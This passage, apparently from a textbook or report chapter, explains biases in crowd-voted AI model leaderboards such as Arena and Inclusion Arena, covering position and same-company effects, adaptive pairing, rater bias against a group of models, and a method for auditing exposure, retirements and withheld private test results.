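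New ways of collecting votes can introduce new biases. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had created from ordinary single-model chats. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

### Inclusion Arena's closer matches

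*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects comparisons inside working AI apps. The app occasionally shows a user several models' answers during a conversation and asks which is best. By July 2025, the platform had 501,003 usable comparisons among at least 49 models from two apps.

A new model starts with placement matches, which find its approximate rank by binary insertion, the sorting method described earlier. With 49 models, this takes about six rounds. The platform then mainly pairs the model with others whose scores are close, and gives extra weight to models with few comparisons.

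The extra weight deals directly with unequal exposure. But the choice of opponents depends on who won, so early luck can stretch the scale, as in adaptive comparative judgement. The platform also picks opponents within a limited range of scores, so it may never directly compare models whose scores are far apart. Including a small share of random pairs would help with both problems. If the models are as close together as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 100 points, this would lose little information.

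### When the raters are biased against a group

Equal exposure doesn't make a ranking fair if raters mark some options down for an irrelevant reason. Suppose voters dislike the writing style of one group of models, and this lowers each model's score by half a logit, or 87 points, when it is compared with a model outside the group. An equally good model outside the group then beats one inside it 62% of the time. Comparisons within the group are unaffected, since both models have the same penalty.

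The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers perfectly, with every score in the group 87 points too low. Any schedule that connects the two groups will produce the same wrong scale in the long run. More comparisons within the group would sort its members more accurately, and more comparisons with outsiders would measure the handicap more precisely, but neither would move the group up.

The pairing rule can still add to the harm if it favours leading models. The handicap then also reduces how often the group is compared, so its scores are less precise as well as too low. Correcting the scores requires information beyond the ordinary votes, such as a test in which raters see the same content in different styles.

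### An exposure audit

An audit can begin with the entry rules, before anyone looks at the votes. The auditor lists what an option needs to qualify, who decides, and which entries they refused. Arena's latest policy admits only "first-party foundation models" that are available worldwide, which seems to exclude a university group's modified version of another developer's model. Developers must also keep their models accessible for at least 30 days after launch, which is easy for a large company but may be hard for a group that pays for its own computers.

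The auditor should next count the comparisons for each option. Older options will have more, so the auditor should divide each total by the number of days the option was available. These daily rates can then be compared between new and old options, or between types of developer. The auditor should also report each score's standard error, because a threefold difference in comparisons matters less when even the smaller total is large.

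Besides the total, a useful record gives the number of different opponents each option faced, their average score and the period in which they met. It also helps to refit the scores without each option in turn, as in the previous section. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed models from a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing the most influential model took out only 6.2% of the votes, but 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. This test is harsher than ordinary retirement, which leaves the old votes in place, but it shows which options most affect the ranking of the others.

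To check removals, the auditor needs dates, reasons and rates for each group. Singh and colleagues found that 80% of proprietary models had been retired, compared with about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. That left about 24 of 119 proprietary models active, and 14 of 124 open ones. The difference is just under two standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance. It might also reflect the models' age or quality, which the auditor should check before attributing it to the removal policy.

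Outsiders can now do much of this checking on Arena's leaderboards, because LMArena published its ranking code in December 2025 and Arena released their full history in April 2026.

Withheld results are much harder to check. Singh and colleagues found that the vote data Arena released left out private battles, so they had to collect their own. The organisers could provide the missing information without naming any unreleased model by printing beside each new score how many variants the developer had tested and how many votes each received. A reader told that a model was the best of ten, with 1,000 votes each, would know that luck alone could have added as much as 17 points to its score.
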